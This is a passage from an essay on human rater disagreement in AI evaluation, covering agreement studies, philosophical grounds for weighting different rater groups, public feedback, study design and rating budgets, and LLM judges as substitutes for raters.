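Two other studies from 2026 show that clinicians can agree about mental-health chatbots, even on conversations about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six experienced clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each one. Agreement between them, measured by alpha, was 0.77. All three gave the same verdict in 74.7% of cases, and two of the three agreed in all but one of the rest.

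These clinicians worked from a form with 30 specific items, and one of the listed faults was failing to tell or remind users that they were talking to an AI. The rubric had already settled the question that divided Raters A and C. They also had training beforehand and feedback after every 30 conversations. But they all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, so they may have shared its outlook from the start.

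In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used a detailed rubric to rate 151 conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time overall and 89.1% on autonomy and boundaries. These figures are not corrected for chance, and most of the models tested scored close to the maximum on boundaries, so clinicians could agree by approving of nearly everything. Agreement was lowest, at 65.7%, on the severity of a person's suicide risk. That fits Jafari and colleagues' finding that suicide is a hard topic, although in *K-Bench* the clinicians were judging the person's condition and not the chatbot's reply.

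Both studies are some evidence that expert disagreement in this field isn't fixed, but they don't refute Jafari and colleagues, because the conversations, scales and measures of agreement all differed. With a detailed rubric, a clinician who thinks AI reminders are unnecessary can still record that one is missing, though the people who write the rubric may then disagree over the same values.

### Disagreements that went away

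In some studies, raters reviewed their own disagreements. The raters of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, first gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then corrected mistakes and marked answers that were different but compatible, which raised agreement to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment, and the raters usually accepted each other's interpretation as valid. Counting the original mismatches would have greatly overestimated how much the raters disagreed.

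Two clinicians also used discussion to resolve disagreements when they scored the severity of stigmatising statements about mental health in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026). They discussed scores that differed by more than one point and agreed on a new score for most of them. The researchers averaged the few that still differed. Some discussions revealed situations that the rubric didn't cover, so in those cases the clinicians were resolving different readings of the criteria. But the final scores don't show whether a clinician was persuaded or just gave way. Jafari and colleagues raise this objection to longer calibration, because they fear the scores would then measure conformity instead of independent judgement.

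In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Tightening the guidelines raised their agreement (alpha) from 0.018 in the first practice round to 0.454 in the third. One rater remained inconsistent, especially towards the end of each batch. The researchers attributed this to tiredness rather than a different view, and left the rater out of the final round. A person's values shouldn't change over an afternoon's work, so inconsistency that increases towards the end of a batch is useful evidence of carelessness.

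Disagreement can shrink when raters simply score the same texts a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their first scores were weakly correlated, but their second scores correlated at 0.678. Each rater's new scores agreed better with the other rater's new scores than with their own old ones. Some of this improvement was probably regression to the mean, because the 250 texts included some on which the first scores were more than 50 points apart, and gaps that large tend to shrink on rescoring.

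*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) is the best attempt to match remedies to causes of disagreement. Raters marked a range on a scale instead of a single point, so the researchers could measure each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. The tasks were to rate the toxicity of 50 online comments and the relatedness of 50 pairs of words. One group saw the items alone, another saw them with context, such as the preceding comment, and a third saw no context but had extra guidelines, which other people had written after discussing their disagreements.

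Context reduced uncertainty about the most ambiguous tenth of the items by 25.7% for toxicity and 21.4% for words. The guidelines reduced disagreement about the most disputed tenth by 11.2% for toxicity and 22.2% for words. The most extreme items would have moved closer to the average anyway when new people rated them, but this would have happened under both remedies. Only context significantly reduced the uncertainty, and only the guidelines significantly reduced the disagreement. However, each tenth was only five of 50 items, and the guidelines had no significant effect on disagreement across all the items. On the most disputed items, they helped about half as much with toxicity as with words, as one would expect if some disagreements about toxicity are about values, though Chen and Zhang say only that such disagreements may be harder to resolve.

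More agreement isn't always an improvement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure for clarifying rubrics with judge models. On a set of text summaries, the clearer rubric made the judges agree more with one another, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Human raters given new guidelines could likewise settle on a reading of a criterion that isn't the one the evaluator needed.

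### A test for the boundaries dispute

None of these studies tried every remedy on the same disagreement to see what remained. For Raters A and C, an evaluator could start by dividing the boundaries criterion into three questions: whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional care, and whether this user needed to be told that it came from an AI. The first two are factual, so the psychiatrists should agree on them almost perfectly. For the third, the evaluator could describe the user in more detail, let the psychiatrists hear each other's reasons, and ask them again a few months later, in private so that neither feels pressure to give way.

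If the psychiatrists still gave different answers, they might disagree about what reminders do. Rater C worried about isolated users who have nobody else to consult, and Rater B about users who close the chat because a reply is cold. Researchers could run a trial to find out how often reminders prevent people from relying too heavily on a chatbot and how often they drive people away. If the psychiatrists accepted the results and still gave different answers, they would be disagreeing about how to weigh one harm against the other. A larger trial couldn't settle that, so the evaluator would have to decide whose answer to use.

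## Whose judgement should count?

Whose answer an evaluator should use depends on what the label is meant to assert, and on what entitles a group to decide.

### What a label asserts

Suppose 40 nurses read the chatbot's reply to the sertraline patient, and 31 call it harmful. A dataset builder could record "this reply is harmful" or "most of the nurses asked judged this reply harmful". The second statement is about the nurses' judgements, so it can be true even if the reply is harmless, and anyone with the raw ratings can check it by counting.

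Philosophers disagree about what could make the first claim true. A moral realist thinks that some things are harmful or wrong regardless of what anyone believes. If nurses call the reply harmful, patients call it harmless, and both groups mean the same thing by "harmful", a realist concludes that at least one group is mistaken, just as it would be if they disagreed about the normal dose.

Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only by the standards of some group. The reply could be harmful by the nurses' standards and harmless by the patients', and neither group would be mistaken. But then the two groups wouldn't be contradicting each other, which makes it hard to explain why they would keep arguing.

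A constructivist thinks moral truths are the outcome of a suitable procedure, such as what people would agree to under fair conditions. On this view, the split suggests that the procedure hasn't happened yet, or that one side is reasoning in a way the procedure doesn't allow, for example by considering only its own convenience, so neither group's majority view is automatically right.

All three philosophers can accept that 31 of 40 nurses called the reply harmful. Gabriel (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that developers can in practice align an AI system only with people's beliefs about value, so they don't first have to establish whether objective values exist.

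This neutrality ends when the evaluator scores a model. An evaluator who takes points off for the reply is treating it as bad, and the nurses' votes justify that only if nurses are good judges of harm or have some right to decide. When a dataset reports each group's votes separately, whoever calculates the score has to decide whose votes should count.

### Five grounds for giving a group weight

The oldest basis for deciding whose judgement should count is competence. In the *Republic*, Plato compares democracy to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. A simple calculation supports this view. If three pharmacists each judge a dose correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. Adding two lay raters who are right 60% of the time lowers the majority's accuracy to 94.3%, even though each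 lay rater does better than chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes an argument by the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some people are more competent than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. He concludes that those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. The argument is weak when the judgements concern drug doses, because an evaluator can test pharmacists on questions with known answers. It is much stronger when they concern how much risk a patient should accept, because no such test exists.

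People affected by a model's decisions have a different kind of claim to be heard. Medieval lawyers took from Roman law the maxim that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. People who will suffer from a mistake have a complaint if others take risks with their interests, however skilfully. Fleisig and colleagues object to averaged labels partly because a model's decisions don't have equal consequences for everyone.

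It is hard to say who counts as affected. The sertraline reply affects the patient most, but it also affects a partner, an employer and the doctor who would treat a relapse. Affected people can also ask for too little. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation. Similarly, a patient whom doctors have often dismissed might rate a curt reply as good.

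Lived experience gives people knowledge that training may not. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and that a guest judges a feast better than the cook. John Dewey writes in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the wearer knows where a shoe pinches, though the shoemaker may know best how to fix it. By analogy, patients should judge whether a reply left them confused or frightened, and clinicians should have more say in how to fix it. But a person's experience covers only some cases, so someone who stopped sertraline easily may underestimate how hard it is for others.

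Citizens have equal standing whether or not they are good judges. Gabriel cites Jeremy Waldron's argument that majority voting respects autonomy because more people live under rules they have endorsed. One person, one vote also treats people as equals. The argument is strongest for AI systems that work like public institutions, such as a chatbot that patients must use to reach a health service. It supports citizens' claim to help decide how cautious that chatbot should be, but not whether 50 mg is a normal dose.

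The last ground is responsibility for the outcome. Max Weber argued in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) that politicians must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. It seems unfair to hold a doctor or developer responsible for advice that other people chose, and people who will never have to answer for a decision have less reason to be careful. However, some mistakes often attract more blame than others. A doctor who expects blame for a relapse, but none for leaving a patient on an unnecessary drug for another year, has a reason to favour caution that has little to do with the patient's interests.

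### When a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that voters choose independently, each with the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases toward 1 as an odd-numbered group grows.

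With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. The table also gives the probability for larger groups. In its last column, all the raters rely on the same evidence, which points to the wrong answer 20% of the time, and each rater interprets it correctly 70% of the time.

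| Number of raters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Same evidence, sometimes misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 67% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

The middle column shows the reverse case of the theorem. If most raters share a misconception, adding more raters makes the wrong label nearly certain.

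The last column follows the model in Dietrich and List's (2004) *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, in which even a huge jury can't be right more often than its evidence points to the truth. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Jurors who interpret this evidence well will convict, and extra jurors will only add votes for the same mistake. All the raters of the sertraline reply see the same short message. If it doesn't mention three earlier relapses, a thousand careful raters could approve advice that is dangerous for this patient.

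Keeping raters apart doesn't make their votes independent in the required sense. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* lists other shared causes of error, including common concepts and methods. Psychiatrists from one school of thought can make the same mistake on an item they never discussed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem that allows for such causes, in which large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups.

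The theorem also fails if raters are answering different questions. Suppose a reply is medically safe but useless, and 100 raters decide whether it is "appropriate". Sixty take the word to mean safe and 40 take it to mean useful, and each rater is right 90% of the time about the question they have in mind. On average, 58 will approve the reply. If the split were reversed, only 42 would. The raters are equally competent in both cases, but the majority label depends on how many of them read the word each way.

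The theorem also requires the correct answer to exist before the vote. Realists can accept this easily. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that constructivists can too, if the society has already constructed the moral facts in question. For a relativist, nurses and patients who apply different standards are answering different questions, so a majority across both groups can't be evidence for a single answer.

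### Four reasons to value disagreement

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) consider what developers lose when they remove disagreement. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for cases where some part of designing, evaluating or aligning an AI system unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement or diversity of perspectives. A majority vote can exclude a minority's view altogether, while an average only weakens it. Homogenization can also happen earlier, when a team decides whom to recruit, or later, when it publishes only the final labels.

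Fazelpour and Fleisher describe homogenization as both an ethical and an epistemic risk, meaning that it concerns knowledge as well as fairness. For example, a content filter that marks harmless posts in African American English as toxic is inaccurate and also unfair to the people who wrote them. They want teams to look for homogenization at each stage instead of waiting for a bad result. The people who collect the ratings can change how they handle disagreement but often can't control what another company later does with the labels.

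They give four epistemic reasons for valuing disagreement. The first is that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and make different mistakes. They may also share more information, because people in a uniform group tend to assume everyone else already knows what they know. The second comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that marginalised people can have an advantage in understanding their own social situation.

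The third reason is that people who disagree are expected to justify their views, and each side has a motive to look for evidence and find faults in the other's case. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which groups that disagreed did better on a well-known logic puzzle. The fourth is that disagreement is evidence about how confident anyone should be. A trusted colleague's doubts about whether a hate-speech filter works are a reason to trust it less, even before the colleague explains them.

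These benefits depend on how the team organises the rating. If it recruits a varied pool, has everyone work alone, and publishes only the majority label, the raters' errors may overlap less, which makes the majority label more reliable. But nobody has to defend a rating, and readers can't see which votes were close. Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who notices a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the model's output. Her colleagues could have learned from her reasons, but in a majority vote her rating counts only as an outlier.

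They recommend collecting justifications as well as ratings, and showing raters some opposing views. Discussion can also spread a mistake or pressure people to conform, so an evaluator should keep the private ratings from both before and after it.

Fazelpour and Fleisher are right that all this applies to factual questions too, since specialists disagree about clinical data. However, their case rests mainly on philosophy and research into human groups, so it doesn't show how much any particular evaluation would improve. They also say that only relevant disagreement matters and that some minority positions don't deserve preserving, but their definition leaves the hardest decision, which positions to preserve, to the evaluator.

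### Belonging to a group and holding its standpoint

Fazelpour and Fleisher explain standpoint theory through three claims. What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. People achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on the oppression they face and resisting it. Those who have achieved one often understand certain subjects better than other people do. The theory therefore doesn't imply that every member of a marginalised group is an expert on its oppression.

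One of their examples is the phrase "Strong Black Woman". An outsider may hear a compliment, while a Black woman who has developed the relevant standpoint may recognise a harmful stereotype, because she has concepts and habits of attention that help her to spot it. Another Black woman may not have had the opportunity to develop these, and somebody outside the group can acquire them by taking part in its collective work.

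Recruiting by demographics alone can therefore miss the knowledge the team wanted. It can also give the team false confidence that it has included the right people. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, where people are more likely to have the standpoint.

This is good advice for finding harms that other raters overlook, but it is a poor way to measure what a whole group wants. Suppose an evaluator recruits from an organisation that supports people through antidepressant withdrawal. Its members may have learned together to tell withdrawal symptoms from returning depression, which is useful for judging the sertraline reply. But patients who are content to stay on the drug have little reason to join. The evaluator would need the members to help find problems, and a broader sample of patients to estimate how many share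 the members' priorities.

### Fair process under reasonable pluralism

Gabriel starts from the fact that people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value, which the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism. Even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles, and considers three options.

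One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a limited set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate, since people defend them on religious grounds, as part of a contract with the state, or as a way to promote welfare. But the most widely supported rights are mostly protections from harm, which leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

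The second approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance. People imagine choosing rules without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. For the sertraline chatbot, they would not know whether they were a patient who could stop easily, a patient who would relapse, or the prescribing doctor. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to choose safety, and suggests more tentatively that they would also choose human control and some priority for the worst off.

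The third is to combine people's views through voting or another form of social choice. Voting can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, which a thought experiment can't. But combining inconsistent preferences raises technical problems, and somebody still has to decide who may vote.

Gabriel writes about general principles for AI, but people who agree on principles often disagree on labels. He cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that converged on five principles, including justice and privacy, but interpreted them differently. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial share of preference data.

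In those cases the rater has to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, who also apply abstract rules to particular cases, and argues that raters currently have too much discretion and too little scrutiny. Even after a fair vote on principles, whichever raters a company happens to hire could hold most of the practical power. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) builds on Gabriel's argument and proposes setting the rules through a fair process of social deliberation, with some room for principles to vary between practices and places. People designing an evaluation have to choose its raters with the same care.

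### Who is "the public"?

Evaluators often say that the public's judgement should count. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a small conference on public feedback at UC Berkeley, shows that "the public" could mean many different people.

The judgements that count could be those of the people who use a system. Dai studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and thinks they were broadly informative about its users and their concerns at the time. But users are only some of the people AI affects. At the conference, Emma Pierson presented polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. An evaluation could therefore find the public satisfied or dissatisfied, depending on which group its designers surveyed.

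Researchers can instead recruit study participants or poll respondents and ask them detailed questions, but these people aren't using the system for their own purposes. Dai also notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the conference couldn't say how this affects who takes part.

The third option is to let anyone report a problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for systems already in use. Reports can reveal harms that no researcher thought to ask about. But people choose whether to report, so 200 complaints about medical advice could come from a serious fault or from a small, well-organised group of users.

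These publics suit different reasons for counting people's judgements. A representative sample fits the principle that everyone has equal standing, and open reporting is a good way to find people with relevant lived experience. A sample of users covers many of the people affected, but it leaves out others, such as a doctor who has never used the chatbot but has to treat its users.

A "global public" is even harder to sample. In August 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) published a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of about 16 per country. If half of a country's 16 respondents approved of something, the standard error would be 12.5 percentage points even with perfect random sampling. Such a survey may be useful for broad questions about the whole sample, but it can't establish what each country's public thinks. CIP's *Democracy and AI* calls the organisation's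 Global Dialogues the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. Even if they are more representative than other surveys, they could still represent many countries poorly.

The public's role also needs defining. *Experimental Publics*, which examines events where members of the public try to make AI systems misbehave, distinguishes instrumental from deliberative feedback. It connects the distinction to a 1920s debate between Dewey and the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that the public could judge the substance of most policies. In an instrumental exercise, people might find failures for the developer to fix, while in a deliberative one they could also argue about what counts as a failure. A developer that runs only instrumental exercises gives the public little authority over its standards.

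### Prejudice, rights and professional interests

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to word an advert so that foreign tenants won't apply, and it does. If 70 of 100 raters call the reply helpful, none of the five grounds gives their verdict much weight. The excluded tenants have the strongest claim to be heard as the people most affected. The raters' equal standing can't justify a vote to deny equal treatment to others. If the raters share a prejudice that leads them to the wrong label, adding more raters like them will only make that label more certain.

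Gabriel warns against automatically counting preferences about how other people should live, some of which are malicious. He also says that wide support doesn't make an oppressive practice acceptable. An evaluator can respond by adding a constraint, such as a rule that discriminatory replies fail regardless of the vote. A relativist who thinks moral truth depends on the majority's own standards can't call that majority mistaken, but can still use another group's standards to support the constraint.

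Evaluators might describe any majority they dislike as prejudiced. If they published the constraint before collecting ratings, and the overruled votes afterwards, others could at least challenge it. Gabriel also points out that past societies accepted serious injustices and that present society may too. That is a reason to distrust majorities, but evaluators' constraints could contain the same kind of error.

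Groups that reject other people's rights raise a related problem. Gabriel wants a process that includes the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate, which implies some limit on those who aren't. The limit can apply to particular judgements without excluding the person. Someone who thinks a wife needs her husband's permission to take contraception shouldn't be able to lower a chatbot's score for answering her privately, but can still judge whether the instructions for taking the pill were clear.

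Experts with a professional interest are harder to deal with, because they often have real knowledge as well. Psychiatrists know a lot about the risks of stopping sertraline, but their work also depends on people consulting them. A preference for "see your doctor" may reflect their knowledge, their interest, or both. One check is to compare the judgements of clinicians who would gain from the referral with those of equally qualified clinicians who wouldn't, such as salaried doctors with long waiting lists.

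The same problem exists among professional AI evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve research organisations that published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many members share funders and staff and have close ties to the AI industry. For example, the chief executive of one organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy. These connections don't show that any particular evaluation is wrong, and people who have worked at AI companies may know best where to look for faults. But if several connected organisations reach the same verdict, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected organisations.

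### A case where the grounds conflict

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between the two earlier replies to the sertraline patient, "wait for a plan" and "here is how people reduce the dose". The second is accurate, recommends involving the prescriber, and leaves the decision to the patient. In invented ratings, 16 of 20 psychiatrists prefer the first reply, and 15 of 20 people who have come off antidepressants prefer the second. A sample of citizens splits evenly. The clinic that plans to offer the chatbot wants the first reply because it would be held responsible for any relapse.

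The psychiatrists should check the dose information first. Even if it is correct, they may object that some people will use it to stop without help. The evaluator can ask them to put numbers on that prediction. Suppose they estimate that, for every 1,000 patients who receive the second reply instead of the first, 100 more will stop safely within a year and 15 more will relapse.

The former patients may answer that the risk is theirs to take, and for one well-informed adult that is a strong argument. But the chatbot will give a similar reply to thousands of people, and those who relapse won't be the ones who benefit. The former patients on the panel also came off their tablets, so they probably resemble the 100 more than the 15. The evaluator should add people who tried to stop and relapsed, tell everyone the psychiatrists' estimate, and ask again. It could also apply Rawls's veil of ignorance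 by asking which reply they would want the chatbot to give if they didn't know which of these patients they would be.

Most of the citizens will never take sertraline, so they have a weaker claim to decide between these two replies, but they have a better claim to help set the general rule on whether a public health service may give adults accurate information about a risky choice. The clinic can reasonably insist that the reply explain the risk of relapse and how to reach a prescriber, and it can refuse to offer the chatbot. But its fear of blame isn't evidence that the second reply is worse for patients.

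The second reply should win on this item if the broader panel of patients still prefers it. The decision is about a risk to patients, they have heard the relevant facts, and the public rule allows this result. Somebody who gave more weight to responsibility could choose the first reply without getting any fact wrong, so the evaluator should publish the psychiatrists' and patients' ratings separately and explain the choice. A hospital that wanted a chatbot for people with several past relapses could then start from the psychiatrists' ratings instead.

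## How are raters recruited, and can language models replace them?

A hospital can start from the psychiatrists' ratings only if the evaluator collected them separately and kept them. The evaluator has to plan for this before recruiting anyone, because two groups must rate the same replies for a proper comparison.

### Designing a study with several groups

The evaluator starts by naming the groups. "Patients" is too vague for the sertraline chatbot, because recruiters could fill the group with people who came off their tablets easily. "People who stopped an antidepressant in the past two years without relapsing" and "people who tried to stop and relapsed" are specific enough to check with a screening question.

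Quotas then keep the people who are easiest to recruit from taking all the places. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with language models. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants came from 75 countries, but the team matched them to the census only in the UK and the US, recruiting 300 people in each to fit quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so even the matched samples may differ from the public in ways the quotas didn't cover. For the sertraline chatbot, a quota for people who have relapsed would probably matter more than one for gender.

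Every group should rate the same replies, with the same instructions and in random order. If there are too many replies for one person, the evaluator can split them into batches and give each batch to several people from every group. Each person should see a few replies twice, to show how often people change their minds.

Asking raters for a reason straight after each rating helps distinguish errors from differences in values. Two raters might give the same rating, one because "I didn't see the part about the doctor" and the other because "it should be my decision".

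The evaluator stores each rating under a code, linked to the background details the rater has agreed to share. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) warns that such details can reveal who somebody is, so it makes sense to ask only for those the analysis will use. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) offers a format for publishing the result, called Croissant-RAI. It has standard fields for the number of people who labelled each item, their demographics, the platform and the instructions. Software can read these fields, so researchers could search for a dataset with enough raters per item without opening each paper.

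### Why the groups need to overlap

PRISM records far more about its raters than most datasets. Before talking to any model, participants described their values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then scored the models' replies, and the dataset links every score to the person who gave it.

But PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, so only one person rated the replies to each. PRISM can show what different people want to talk about and how one person's scores relate to their stated values, but not whether two groups disagree about the same reply. HUMAINE has the same limitation. DICES-350 can show such disagreement because all of its raters judged all 350 conversations.

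### More items or more raters per item?

Having several people rate each item is expensive, so the evaluator has to decide whether to use a fixed number of ratings for more items or for more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*. They generated artificial human ratings that resembled five real sets of labels, along with answers from two artificial models. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's had noise mixed in, so A was better by construction. They checked which combinations of items and raters per item would let a statistical test detect that A was better, using totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item.

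The answer depended on the metric. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the human majority. Total variation measures the difference between the full spread of the model's answers and that of the human answers. If 60% of people call a reply safe and a model says "safe" 80% of the time, the model's answer counts as accurate, but total variation includes the 20-point gap.

The table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference at one noise level, and the number of raters per item that worked best within that budget.

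| Ratings that the simulation imitated | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
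| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. They say that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator balances the number of items and the number of raters per item well. When the goal is to match a majority vote, they recommend more items rather than more raters per item.

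The advice to use more than ten raters is reasonable for anyone who cares about disagreement, but the larger numbers in the table are hard to take literally. With 80 raters per conversation, 500 ratings cover only six conversations, and with 240 raters per tweet, 250 ratings cover only one tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because model B is noisier on every item. A real chatbot may answer questions about doses well and questions about pregnancy badly, and six conversations might easily not show this. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and didn't check their results by collecting new ratings.

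The simulation also treated every rating as independent, but a strict rater is strict on item after item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulation by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave them. For toxicity, where each person had rated a batch of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the same comparison needed 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per item, whereas the earlier simulation had needed 1,000 with one rater per item. Tracking raters can't explain most of that increase, because the new method also needed 5,000 ratings without tracking them. The recommended numbers seem to depend heavily on how researchers simulate the ratings, so 1,000 is best read as a minimum.

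Other studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, with 1,000 items, one measure of error required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when one rater judged each document than when two raters judged half as many documents. However, it had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test ten or more.

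### A budget for two groups

All these studies treat the raters as one pool. An evaluator who wants to compare groups needs enough raters from each group on each item.

In an invented example, the clinic can afford 1,000 ratings from former patients and 1,000 from psychiatrists. Each person rates 20 replies, so it recruits 50 people from each group. About half of each group approves of a typical reply, and the true gap between the groups varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With *n* raters per group on each of *N* replies, the standard errors are:

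gap on one reply = √(0.5 ÷ *n*)

average gap = √(0.2² ÷ *N* + 0.5 ÷ (*n* × *N*))

| Replies | Raters per group on each reply | Standard error, gap on one reply | Standard error, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 32 points | 2.6 points |
| 40 | 25 | 14 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 50 | 10 points | 5.0 points |

(Lasting differences in strictness between people would add the same uncertainty to the last column in all three plans.)

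The first plan is best for finding out whether psychiatrists are stricter overall, but it provides almost no information about any single reply. The third can detect a large disagreement about a particular reply, but only if that reply is among the 20.

As a compromise, the clinic could work in two stages. It could use half its ratings on 100 replies with five raters per group, then have 50 new people from each group rate the ten replies with the widest gaps. This takes 25 more recruits per group, and the first stage is a crude filter. The two panels of five will differ by at least two votes 66% of the time if 70% of former patients and 30% of psychiatrists approve of a reply, but they will also differ by that much 34% of the time if half of each group approves. The evaluator should estimate the gaps from the second stage alone, because some of the ten replies will have shown wide gaps in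 the first stage by chance.

### Replies that differ enough to disagree about

Even a well-designed study will find little disagreement if the replies are all alike. If every reply tells the sertraline patient to wait for a doctor's plan, former patients who would have preferred different advice cannot show it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) shows that this problem is common. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose the best of four replies to each. One reply was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. The researchers had prepared the other three so that two leaned towards opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the requests concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional or religious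 values versus secular ones, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus individual autonomy ("self-expression"). The researchers then had 21 language models write their own answers to the same requests.

People in every country were spread across both contrasts, but nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and they covered only 41% of people's scores. That figure is rough because each person's score on a contrast was based on about seven choices. Someone choosing at random among the three prepared replies would typically score 0.15 away from the midpoint of a 0-to-1 scale, so part of the spread among people is probably due to chance.

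Evidence from outside the survey shows that the models' answers are alike. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set contained a traditional reply 15% of the time and a survival reply 30% of the time. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help, but asking one model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues also used messages from PRISM to test whether models could learn a preference from each kind of reply. A judge model chose the reply that best fitted a given value, and they trained other models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, the trained models hardly changed. With deliberately varied replies from a single model, fine-tuned models beat their original versions on the target value in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. This shows that varied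 replies make a preference easier to learn. It doesn't show how many people hold that preference, because a judge model made the choices.

They used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. At the start of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied replies and an ordinary one. They explained 44% of all their choices. At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, which makes the dataset much better than PRISM for studying disagreement. But if ten raters are split evenly between two groups, each group has only five, as in the clinic's first plan.

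Deliberately varied replies are good for finding out what people want, but ranking existing chatbots requires rating what those chatbots actually say, even if their replies are all much the same.

### Can a model take one rater's place?

Recruiting 50 people from every group is slow, so evaluators may want a language model to supply some of the ratings. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether this is justified. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. In nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed.

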